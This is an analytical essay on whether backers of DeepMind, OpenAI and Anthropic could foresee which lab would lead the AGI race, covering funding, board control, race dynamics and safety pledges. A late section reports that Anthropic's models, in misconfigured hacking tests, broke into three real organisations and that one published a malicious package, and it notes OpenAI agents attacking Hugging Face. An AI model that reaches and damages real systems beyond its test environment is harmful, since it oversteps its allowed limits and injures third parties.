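Karnofsky thought little of SIAI's work, but he partly agreed with Yudkowsky on this point. He told Tallinn that if someone suddenly had an AGI that could design superweapons, a day's head start could be decisive and a week's would be plenty. But he thought it much more likely that people working with narrower AI tools would change the world first.

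DeepMind's early history fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. A small team got ahead, but that took years, and the team soon needed a giant company's money and computers. This doesn't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky was talking about what happens once AI can do the work of AI researchers, and DeepMind was nowhere near that in 2014. A later section covers that stage.

### Watching the best-funded projects

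If AGI takes enormous resources, the leading project should be easier to spot. Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on how intelligence agencies could monitor the field. Bostrom suggests that watching the several best-resourced projects may be enough to keep track of the leader. Preventing all work would take much wider surveillance, since many small groups can make some progress. Brain emulation would need a lot of equipment, but AI research "requires only a personal computer", and people can do some of the theory with pen and paper. Even so, he thought most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI would be fairly easy to identify.

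Someone who looked only at funding in 2010 would have watched Google and missed DeepMind, which raised about £2 million at the start. Watching people would have worked better, since Hassabis was going to conferences and telling investors what he wanted to build. By the time Bostrom's book came out in 2014, DeepMind was easy to find because it belonged to Google, one of the richest companies in the world. Hassabis had also just rejected another buyer because it had too few computers, which suggested that the work already needed more computing power than a personal computer could provide.

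### Was it a good bet?

Backing DeepMind worked remarkably well as a way to find a strong contender early. Mallaby says DeepMind was "way ahead" when OpenAI started at the end of 2015, and didn't really worry about competition until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Perhaps it should have worried sooner. According to *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much AI would improve just from making models bigger, and fell behind for a while. As part of Google, it is still a contender at the end of 2026. But Tallinn's nearly 180 startup investments include about half a dozen AI research labs. Spreading investments this way is sensible when you don't know who will win, so his early bet on DeepMind is weaker evidence that the winner can be picked in advance.

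The board seat gave him some influence, but it's hard to name a decision that it changed. He lost the seat years before DeepMind faced its most important choices about AGI, so the bet clearly failed to preserve his influence until it mattered.

It is less clear whether this early backing made the race more dangerous. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful team, something like a new Manhattan Project. If that had worked, helping him early might have prevented a race. It's also possible that Google would have built a similar lab without him, with leaders who worried less. But DeepMind's success inside Google gave Musk and his allies a reason to start OpenAI, which set off the rush of 2022. The reviewer of Mallaby's book doubts that a race was inevitable and puts much of the blame on Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. DeepMind's backers could hardly have foreseen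 this particular rivalry, but a rival was likely to emerge once one company pulled ahead.

By 2023 Tallinn had also invested in Anthropic, and he was disappointed that the labs he had funded wouldn't sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He said people in the industry were worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would deal with the problem.

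## OpenAI, 2015 to 2023: the outsider that overtook the favourite

After Google bought DeepMind, others in Silicon Valley besides Musk worried that Google would get to AGI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab whose mission would be to create the first general AI. These emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives* collects them with many others.

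OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders included Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher who left Google to join. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time and that "there was no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Musk was particularly afraid of DeepMind under Hassabis. He suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's "one ring to rule them all" mindset, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, his enmity would be close to the maximum of 1. Brockman sounded less hostile in 2018, when he wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI wouldn't risk destroying the world in a close race.

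The founders planned to counter Google by spreading AI widely, so that nobody could control it alone. Within weeks, Hassabis told Musk in an email, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, that open-sourcing AI wouldn't magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever then told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI's main remaining differences from DeepMind were its non-profit structure and its founders' intentions.

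### Why Google was the favourite

In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a Google AI lab then separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which was as many as DeepMind had rented from Brain for a single project, the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work on AI at Musk's car company, Tesla, compared the money and researchers of institutions working on AI. Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and Google's parent company had made around $20 billion in profit. OpenAI's non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all its other donors, according to OpenAI (2024).

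Karpathy thought that AI progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, and that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. Anyone could copy a new algorithm from a published paper almost at once, but running it at scale took a great deal of money. A poor lab that published its work might therefore be helping Google for free. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for the research by selling self-driving cars. He could see no other way to reach Google's scale within a decade.

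Musk agreed with him, but he also stood to gain from that conclusion. In autumn 2017 he had asked for most of the shares in a planned for-profit OpenAI, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever told him that this could give him absolute control over AGI, which they all feared Hassabis would get. After those talks failed, Musk wanted OpenAI to merge with Tesla, and his case for the merger was stronger if OpenAI's prospects looked poor.

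Musk may also have said different things to different people. On 31 January 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In an email that same month, quoted by TechCentral.ie, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote to colleagues that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Nadella's account is second-hand, but it is a reason for caution about any one insider's view of who was ahead.

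### Musk's estimate of zero

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. On 26 December that year he emailed the remaining founders that, "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI's probability of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was 0 per cent, "Not 1%". He wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI (2024) published the email while fighting his lawsuit.

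The forecast was conditional on nothing dramatic changing, and quite a lot did change, so it isn't as bad as the release of ChatGPT less than four years later makes it look. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $13 billion in total by 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* and Silicon Republic's *Microsoft's OpenAI focus stemmed from Google fears, email suggests* (2024). OpenAI also shifted its research from games and robots towards language.

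Musk was right that donations wouldn't be enough for OpenAI, but he overestimated how much more money it would need. About $10 billion of Microsoft's money came in 2023, after ChatGPT. That leaves about $3 billion for 2019 to 2022, or less than $1 billion a year. OpenAI therefore became a serious rival to Google with several times the "several hundred million" that Musk had dismissed, but much less than the billions a year he said it needed.

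He also seems to have underestimated OpenAI's chance of raising the money. In January 2018 Brockman had told him that people had a "very large appetite" for investing in OpenAI. That March, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported that four or five large companies were interested. Nine days before Musk's estimate of zero, Altman had told him that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft.

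### How OpenAI got ahead

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, when OpenAI was mostly focused on other work. Sutskever's updates to Musk that month were largely about robot hands and the video game Dota 2, and he described self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with each other, as a key path to AGI. In August, OpenAI's program beat a top human player at one-on-one Dota. Sutskever later testified that the win was a big public sign that OpenAI could compete with DeepMind, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

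The Dota work also changed how OpenAI's leaders thought about scale. In February 2016 Sutskever had told Musk that massive computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people. By June 2017 he thought 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly.

OpenAI then applied this approach to the transformer, releasing its first GPT model in 2018 and a larger one in 2019. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. That was about 500 times as many as BERT-large had, a Google language model from 2018. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

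Work on this scale needed Microsoft's computers as well as its money, and Microsoft had to be persuaded to provide them. In 2017 OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for its Dota project. A Microsoft executive told Nadella that the cost made this a "non-starter", according to GeekWire. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) describes other executives who doubted that OpenAI was near a breakthrough but didn't want to lose it to Amazon.

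In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, admitted in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss the labs' game-playing programs as stunts. The labs had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own BERT-large, even with Google's design to follow, and Scott thought the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in scale. Nadella replied that this was why he wanted to do the OpenAI deal. Scott's email later became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google (Nadella and Scott (2019), in *Thoughts on OpenAI*).

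OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It spread so fast that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it widely, and in April 2022 it had announced PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. So by then Google may have been behind mainly in turning its research into something people could use. OpenAI's lead became much clearer in March 2023, when it released GPT-4, which was better than anything Google offered the public.

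### What an observer could have foreseen

Google published the transformer, so any lab with enough computers could use it. Karpathy had made the same point about new algorithms in general, but he was worried that Google would copy OpenAI, whereas here OpenAI copied Google. Publishing an idea helps whichever lab can make the most of it, which may not be the richest.

Insiders could see by mid-2017 that OpenAI was betting on scale, but they didn't know where the bet would succeed. When Altman updated Musk in December 2018, he began with Dota and robot hands, then turned to language and said he hoped to have a good dialogue bot the following year. In July 2017, Sutskever had predicted convincing chatbots within three years. That was fairly close if GPT-3 counts, but he also expected robotics to be "completely solved" and AI to win programming competitions consistently by then, and neither happened.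 Outsiders had much better evidence once GPT-3 came out in 2020.

An observer could have roughly foreseen that a big company would invest in OpenAI. Microsoft had plenty of money, a cloud business and a reason to fear Google. But in 2017 its executives would have said that OpenAI wanted too much. ChatGPT's popularity was probably the hardest step to predict, since it surprised OpenAI too.

An observer in 2018 could reasonably have considered Google the favourite and still given OpenAI a real chance. To give OpenAI no chance, the observer would have had to be sure that nobody would pay for its computers, and even the available emails didn't support that certainty.

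### Open Philanthropy buys a board seat

In 2011 Karnofsky doubted that anyone knew enough about AGI to be much help. By 2017 he was running Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and had come to see AI as one of its priorities. That March it announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with another director. He planned to visit about once a week.

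OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy suggested the larger partnership. Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to one of the few companies or non-profits that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, had top researchers and were advancing the field. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, and that Vicarious might fit too. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "extraordinarily important", with far more influence than groups that worked only on safety.

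Open Philanthropy was betting on an influential project more than predicting that OpenAI would finish first. It also expected to learn about the field, meet leading researchers and make safety work more respectable, whether or not OpenAI won.

Open Philanthropy disclosed obvious conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Knowing people inside a lab makes it easier to judge its work and intentions, but harder to be objective about whether to fund it.

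Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, to Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the real benefit was the approval of a leading safety funder, which would be vouching for a lab that was also trying to make AI more powerful.

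The $30 million probably mattered more than it seemed to at the time. It was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion in pledges OpenAI had announced, but more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million its non-profit actually raised. The promised $10 million a year would also have been useful in late 2017, when Musk withheld funding during negotiations and another donor, Reid Hoffman, had to cover salaries.

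A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* remembered it differently, saying that Altman would have loved to have Open Philanthropy involved but wouldn't have minded if it said no. The discussion also includes the objection that the grant didn't create OpenAI. That is correct, since OpenAI was founded more than a year before the grant, but it doesn't settle how much the grant helped OpenAI grow.

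### What Karnofsky could change

It is hard to find a decision that Karnofsky's seat changed. The clearest sign of him using his leverage comes from September 2017, when Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and had possibly offered a larger donation if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman suggested that the donation might be $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed.

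OpenAI dropped that plan, mainly because the founders couldn't agree with Musk. In March 2019 it created a for-profit company anyway, with Karnofsky still on the board. By then its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars, so $100 million would not have been enough to change their minds.

The new structure did include safeguards. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in it. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. The board could also cancel investors' and employees' shares if safety required it, as Altman later told Musk. Karnofsky may have helped to get some of these terms, but nothing in the published emails shows it. The defence of him in the online discussion is only that he reminded the other leaders about safety and governance and encouraged them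 to spend time on both.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. The board therefore still had safety-minded members when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

### The board's failed removal of Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, including Toner and Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the formal authority to do this. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within days, and Toner and most of the others who had voted against him left the board.

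In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's suggestion that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They expected that once a company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual. In 2023 the board lost because the employees could leave. The company would have been worth little without them, and the directors had no way to make them stay.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had a say in who joined next. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later became a director. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. But Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's money and computers, so its views would have been hard to ignore.

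In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk's lawsuit asked the court to undo this. OpenAI's lawyers replied that a non-profit board still ran the company and that its mission had not changed. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

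Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and told the court, "I gave them free funding to create a startup," according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He had used almost the same words in September 2017, when he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless its founders committed to staying. He had seen the danger early, but his only real leverage was to withhold money, and he lost it once OpenAI could raise funds elsewhere.

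### Judging the bet

Open Philanthropy did well at identifying a leading project early. OpenAI had about 40 employees in early 2017, and both labs that Open Philanthropy thought fitted best are still contenders at the end of 2026. But it could be right without choosing between them, and OpenAI took the lead using an idea from Google Brain, a lab that wasn't on Open Philanthropy's list.

It also gained some influence, since Karnofsky, its director, had a vote on OpenAI's board and regular access to the staff. How much he changed is unclear, partly because boards rarely explain who persuaded whom. But that influence didn't last. Karnofsky left the board before ChatGPT was released, and when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, two years after Karnofsky's departure, Altman was reinstated within days.

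Whether the grant made the race more dangerous depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that DeepMind planned to use its lead to work on safety, and that the founding of OpenAI ruined the plan. On that view, strengthening OpenAI made the race more dangerous. But the plan relied on Google letting DeepMind slow down, and Google had already failed to give DeepMind the outside oversight it had promised. Microsoft also wanted to catch up with Google and might have funded another lab if OpenAI had not existed.

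The case for the grant is that OpenAI was going to grow anyway, and a safety-minded director might have made it more careful. Some of the safety work there was useful. Christiano and others developed a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make the systems do what people want. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass audience, so the method also helped to start the commercial race.

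## Anthropic, 2021 to 2026: a safety-focused team at the front

By the time ChatGPT set off that race, several of the people behind GPT-3 had left OpenAI to start a competitor. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 because he was worried about its approach to safety, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. He has since said there was little point in arguing with someone else's vision when he could take people he trusted and pursue his own. He founded Anthropic in 2021. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists his co-founders as his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

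Anthropic is the strongest case for picking a team in advance. Its first investors backed a small group largely because it seemed careful, and within six years that group was at the front of the race.

### What the first backers knew

Jaan Tallinn, the early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. NDTV Profit, citing the data firm PitchBook, says the round valued the company at about $461 million, while CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* gives $623 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which had made the 2017 grant to OpenAI, and they were now backing people who had left OpenAI.

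Tallinn still wanted his money to replace that of careless investors. He asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital firms first, so that his own investment would not speed up AI, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. But Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table* reports that venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they thought its unusual structure and focus on safety made it a bad bet. If few of them were offering money in 2021, Tallinn had little money to replace, and his investment probably helped create a new AGI project.

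The evidence in the team's favour was mostly public. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan had led OpenAI's research on scaling laws, as Projects of AI points out. Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors fall as its size, training data and computing power grow. Readers of those papers could tell that the team knew how to build the best language models of the time and roughly what it would gain by spending more, though it lacked money and computers.

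Tallinn doesn't seem to have been predicting a winner, though. He didn't expect Anthropic to be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's retelling of a CNBC report. CzechCrunch reports that he told the Estonian newspaper Äripäev he invests in AI companies to be there and talk to people. He was betting that the team would be careful and that a careful team would be worth having in the field.

The next round, in 2022, raised $580 million and was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who also gave money to AI safety. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024, and the largest buyer was a fund owned by Abu Dhabi.

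Commercial investors came in after ChatGPT. Clark, in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*, reports that in early 2023 Spark Capital was leading a round that valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion before the new money, although the company had made very little revenue. The round closed in May at $450 million and a valuation of $5 billion. Spark's investment was the largest in its history. The partner who led the deal told Forbes that it was a leap of faith, "but this was the team that built GPT-3", evidence that had been available to everyone in 2021.

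### The argument for a careful company at the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained why people who fear AGI might try to build it. It expected AI to advance very quickly and thought nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Small models, for example, are bad at constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a list of principles. Safety researchers with access only to weak models might therefore spend years on the wrong problems.

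Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that safety research of this kind could speed up a dangerous technology. It said it generally wouldn't publish work that made models more capable. It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it.

*Core Views* also considers the possibility that making advanced AI safe is close to impossible. Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence and warn the world, so that it could stop anyone from building advanced AI. This promise was easier to make in 2023, when the company had little revenue to lose.

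In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky wrote that a cautious group that moves slowly may let a reckless one get ahead, but if it hurries, it may step on a mine itself. He thought a cautious group near the front could find a safe path, warn others about the mines and stop reckless groups from copying its route. In 2023 he wrote that an AI company could improve the situation enormously if it was among the leaders and made reducing risk a priority, though he added that AI companies can also do harm. Karnofsky is not a neutral judge, since he is married to Daniela Amodei and went to work for Anthropic in 2025.

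Anthropic hopes to set norms for the industry through what Dario Amodei has called a "race to the top". If one company adopts a precaution that customers and job applicants like, other companies have a reason to copy it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, although governments were also pressing for such policies.

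*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said he wanted the company to improve the whole industry, whether or not it was ahead. If that is possible, Anthropic's backers could get what they wanted even if another company builds AGI first, as long as Anthropic stays close enough to the front for its example to matter.

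The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a much less comfortable argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), that a job at Anthropic can be worth taking even if a wiser world wouldn't let any company do what Anthropic is doing. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined anyway to help shape Claude's character, because he thought the work could do some good in the world as it was.

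### From $5 billion to the stock market

For a while, Anthropic looked like a doubtful investment even to people who only wanted a profit. When it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, it was still behind OpenAI, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released a strong model, R1. Notable Capital put about a tenth of the American part of its fund into the round, a bet that looked eccentric at the time, according to Faisal (2026) in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*.

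Revenue then grew rapidly. It was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which draws on the company's filing and the press. Moran reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. About half of the $33.2 billion came between July and September.

Anthropic's valuation also rose. It was about $380 billion in early 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach* (2026). In May the company raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, which almost made it the first private company worth a trillion dollars, according to Roytburg's *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (2026).

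Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, the company was worth around $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) bases its $1.3 trillion figure on the closing price, apparently without counting options and other shares not yet issued.

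Within five days the shares were trading below $83, and by 1 December they were above $110 again. Investors with a lot of money at stake were clearly unsure what the company was worth. Commentators also disagreed about who its main rival was. On 26 November Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google as the two contenders.

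Pejic's case against OpenAI is mainly financial. Anthropic took in about $17 billion between July and September and OpenAI about $10 billion, while OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. He also says Anthropic gets 55 per cent of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. The 55 per cent figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, and leaves out much of what Google sells as part of larger packages.

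### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Tallinn himself partly accepts this objection. According to CzechCrunch, he told the Wall Street Journal that it was great to have a company so focused on safety, but that it was also proliferation. Loury's model illustrates his concern. If four projects each have a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected wait for AGI is two and a half years. A fifth project with the same rate cuts it to two years, however good its developers' intentions.

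Anthropic's defenders can reply that its founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI. If their departure slowed OpenAI as much as Anthropic's work sped up the field, the field's overall pace wouldn't have changed. Anthropic also had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it, so it didn't start the rush of 2022.

This defence works well for the first two years but is much weaker for the years since. A second company could raise money that OpenAI alone might never have attracted. Google had put $400 million into Anthropic by early 2023, while developing its own models. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). By thezvi's reading, Anthropic's filing presents AI that helps to build better AI as central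 to the business, and lists losing to rivals as the consequence of not having it. It is hard to believe that a company spending on that scale has not affected how fast its competitors move.

The remaining defence is that AGI is coming anyway, but that claim has become truer partly because people acted on it, since Anthropic's success is now one reason other companies expect a race. Moskovitz seems to have lost patience with the argument. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, 2026).

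### The pledge to pause

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month. Critics thought the company had given up its most important promise as soon as keeping it seemed likely to require a sacrifice.

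Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone lets others take the lead, and they may take less care. Its new policy also commits it to publishing reports on the risks of its models and plans for reducing them. Anthropic wasn't the first to make its promises conditional. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

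The change is close to what the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would predict, in which a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. It also weakens the argument about norms, because companies that copy one another's promises can also copy the exceptions.

How Anthropic would act under pressure is unclear. In his message on the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). thezvi, a critic who read the filing closely, concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. The two positions may be compatible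 if Anthropic would delay a particular model it thought unsafe while continuing to develop at the general pace, but they conflict if that pace is itself dangerous.

Anthropic has at least once kept limits on the use of Claude and been penalised for it. In the same week that it changed the policy, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously given to companies linked to Russia and China, according to Spider's Web. The same evening, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon. Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart in the backlash, so the refusal also won Anthropic customers.

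Spider's Web is less flattering about the episode, because Claude had already been running on American military intelligence networks for a year and a half through the contractor Palantir. The refusal is still decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders will turn down a powerful customer over something they care about, but it gives little support to the idea of a race to the top, since the nearest rival took the contract within hours.

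### Breaches during tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anadolu Agency, the breaches went back to April and happened because the company had misconfigured the tests, which let the models reach real systems. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

This is awkward for a company whose backers chose it for its caution. Testing dangerous abilities in a sealed environment is work a safety-focused company should do well. Anthropic also rests on the theory that working with frontier models makes everyone safer, but in this case the safety testing caused the damage.

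Anthropic's best defense is that it looked for the breaches and told the public about them, so others can now check their own tests for the same mistake. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that month, so Anthropic wasn't unusually careless. But that defends Anthropic only as no worse than its main rival, and the argument for backing it was that it would be noticeably better. Three breaches are too few to show which company is more careful, particularly when outsiders learn mostly about incidents that companies choose to disclose.

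### Who controls the company now

After the DeepMind sale and the failed attempt to remove Altman, a backer might look first at who can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes how control is divided between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the co-founders. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. The co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

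The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could appoint directors who would. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi, who also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

OpenAI's directors found out in 2023 that they couldn't act against the staff. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on certain matters, which at least makes clear in advance who would win such a dispute. If the founders and employees agree that the company should continue, the trust can't reliably stop them. The trust could still help if the founders are divided, since each founder has one vote on how to use the special share.

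Anthropic's early backers have very little say in how the company is run. Tallinn owns about 1.15 per cent of it. Moskovitz could attend board meetings as an observer but not vote, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit personally. Spark's partner was the only investor with a board seat when Forbes profiled her in 2026.

Anthropic can answer that it limited investors' power on purpose. According to one of Newcomer's sources, it told investors that it wanted to keep any single venture firm's stake below 2 per cent. Rules that keep a worried philanthropist from influencing the company also restrain a fund that wants faster growth. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, but they supply much of Anthropic's computing, and a supplier on that scale can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

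The backers did get a lot of money to spend. Tallinn put in about $60 million over two rounds, and at the listing price his shares were worth $15.6 billion, or 260 times as much. Ámbito reports that he had given more than $140 million to work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, so the stake is worth over a hundred times that. If he spends it well, the money could matter more than a board seat would have. The stake also gives people who want AI to slow down a large financial interest in a company that might lose value if it did.

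### Skill or survivorship?

In hindsight, it is easy to see why Anthropic succeeded and to forget similar bets that didn't work out. Tallinn also invested in Conjecture, which works on controlling advanced AI and has not reached the front of the race. In 2017, Open Philanthropy thought Vicarious might be a promising AGI project, but Google's parent company bought it in 2022 and it ended up in robotics.

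Inflection AI is probably the closest comparison to Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 and often talked about safety. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of about $4 billion, close to Anthropic's valuation a month earlier. Within a year Microsoft had hired Suleyman and most of his staff. An investor comparing the two companies in mid-2023 would have seen famous founders, rich backers and a chatbot at each. Anthropic's team had more experience training the largest language models, which may explain the different outcomes, but many well-informed people invested in Inflection.

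Adept and Character.AI, each co-founded by researchers who helped invent the transformer, also lost their leaders to bigger companies in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence that year and raised about $3 billion by the following spring, but it isn't among the leading projects at the end of 2026. Pejic thinks even Meta and xAI, which have far more money, lack clout in the market. Companies with a brilliant team, a safety mission or a huge budget have still fallen behind.

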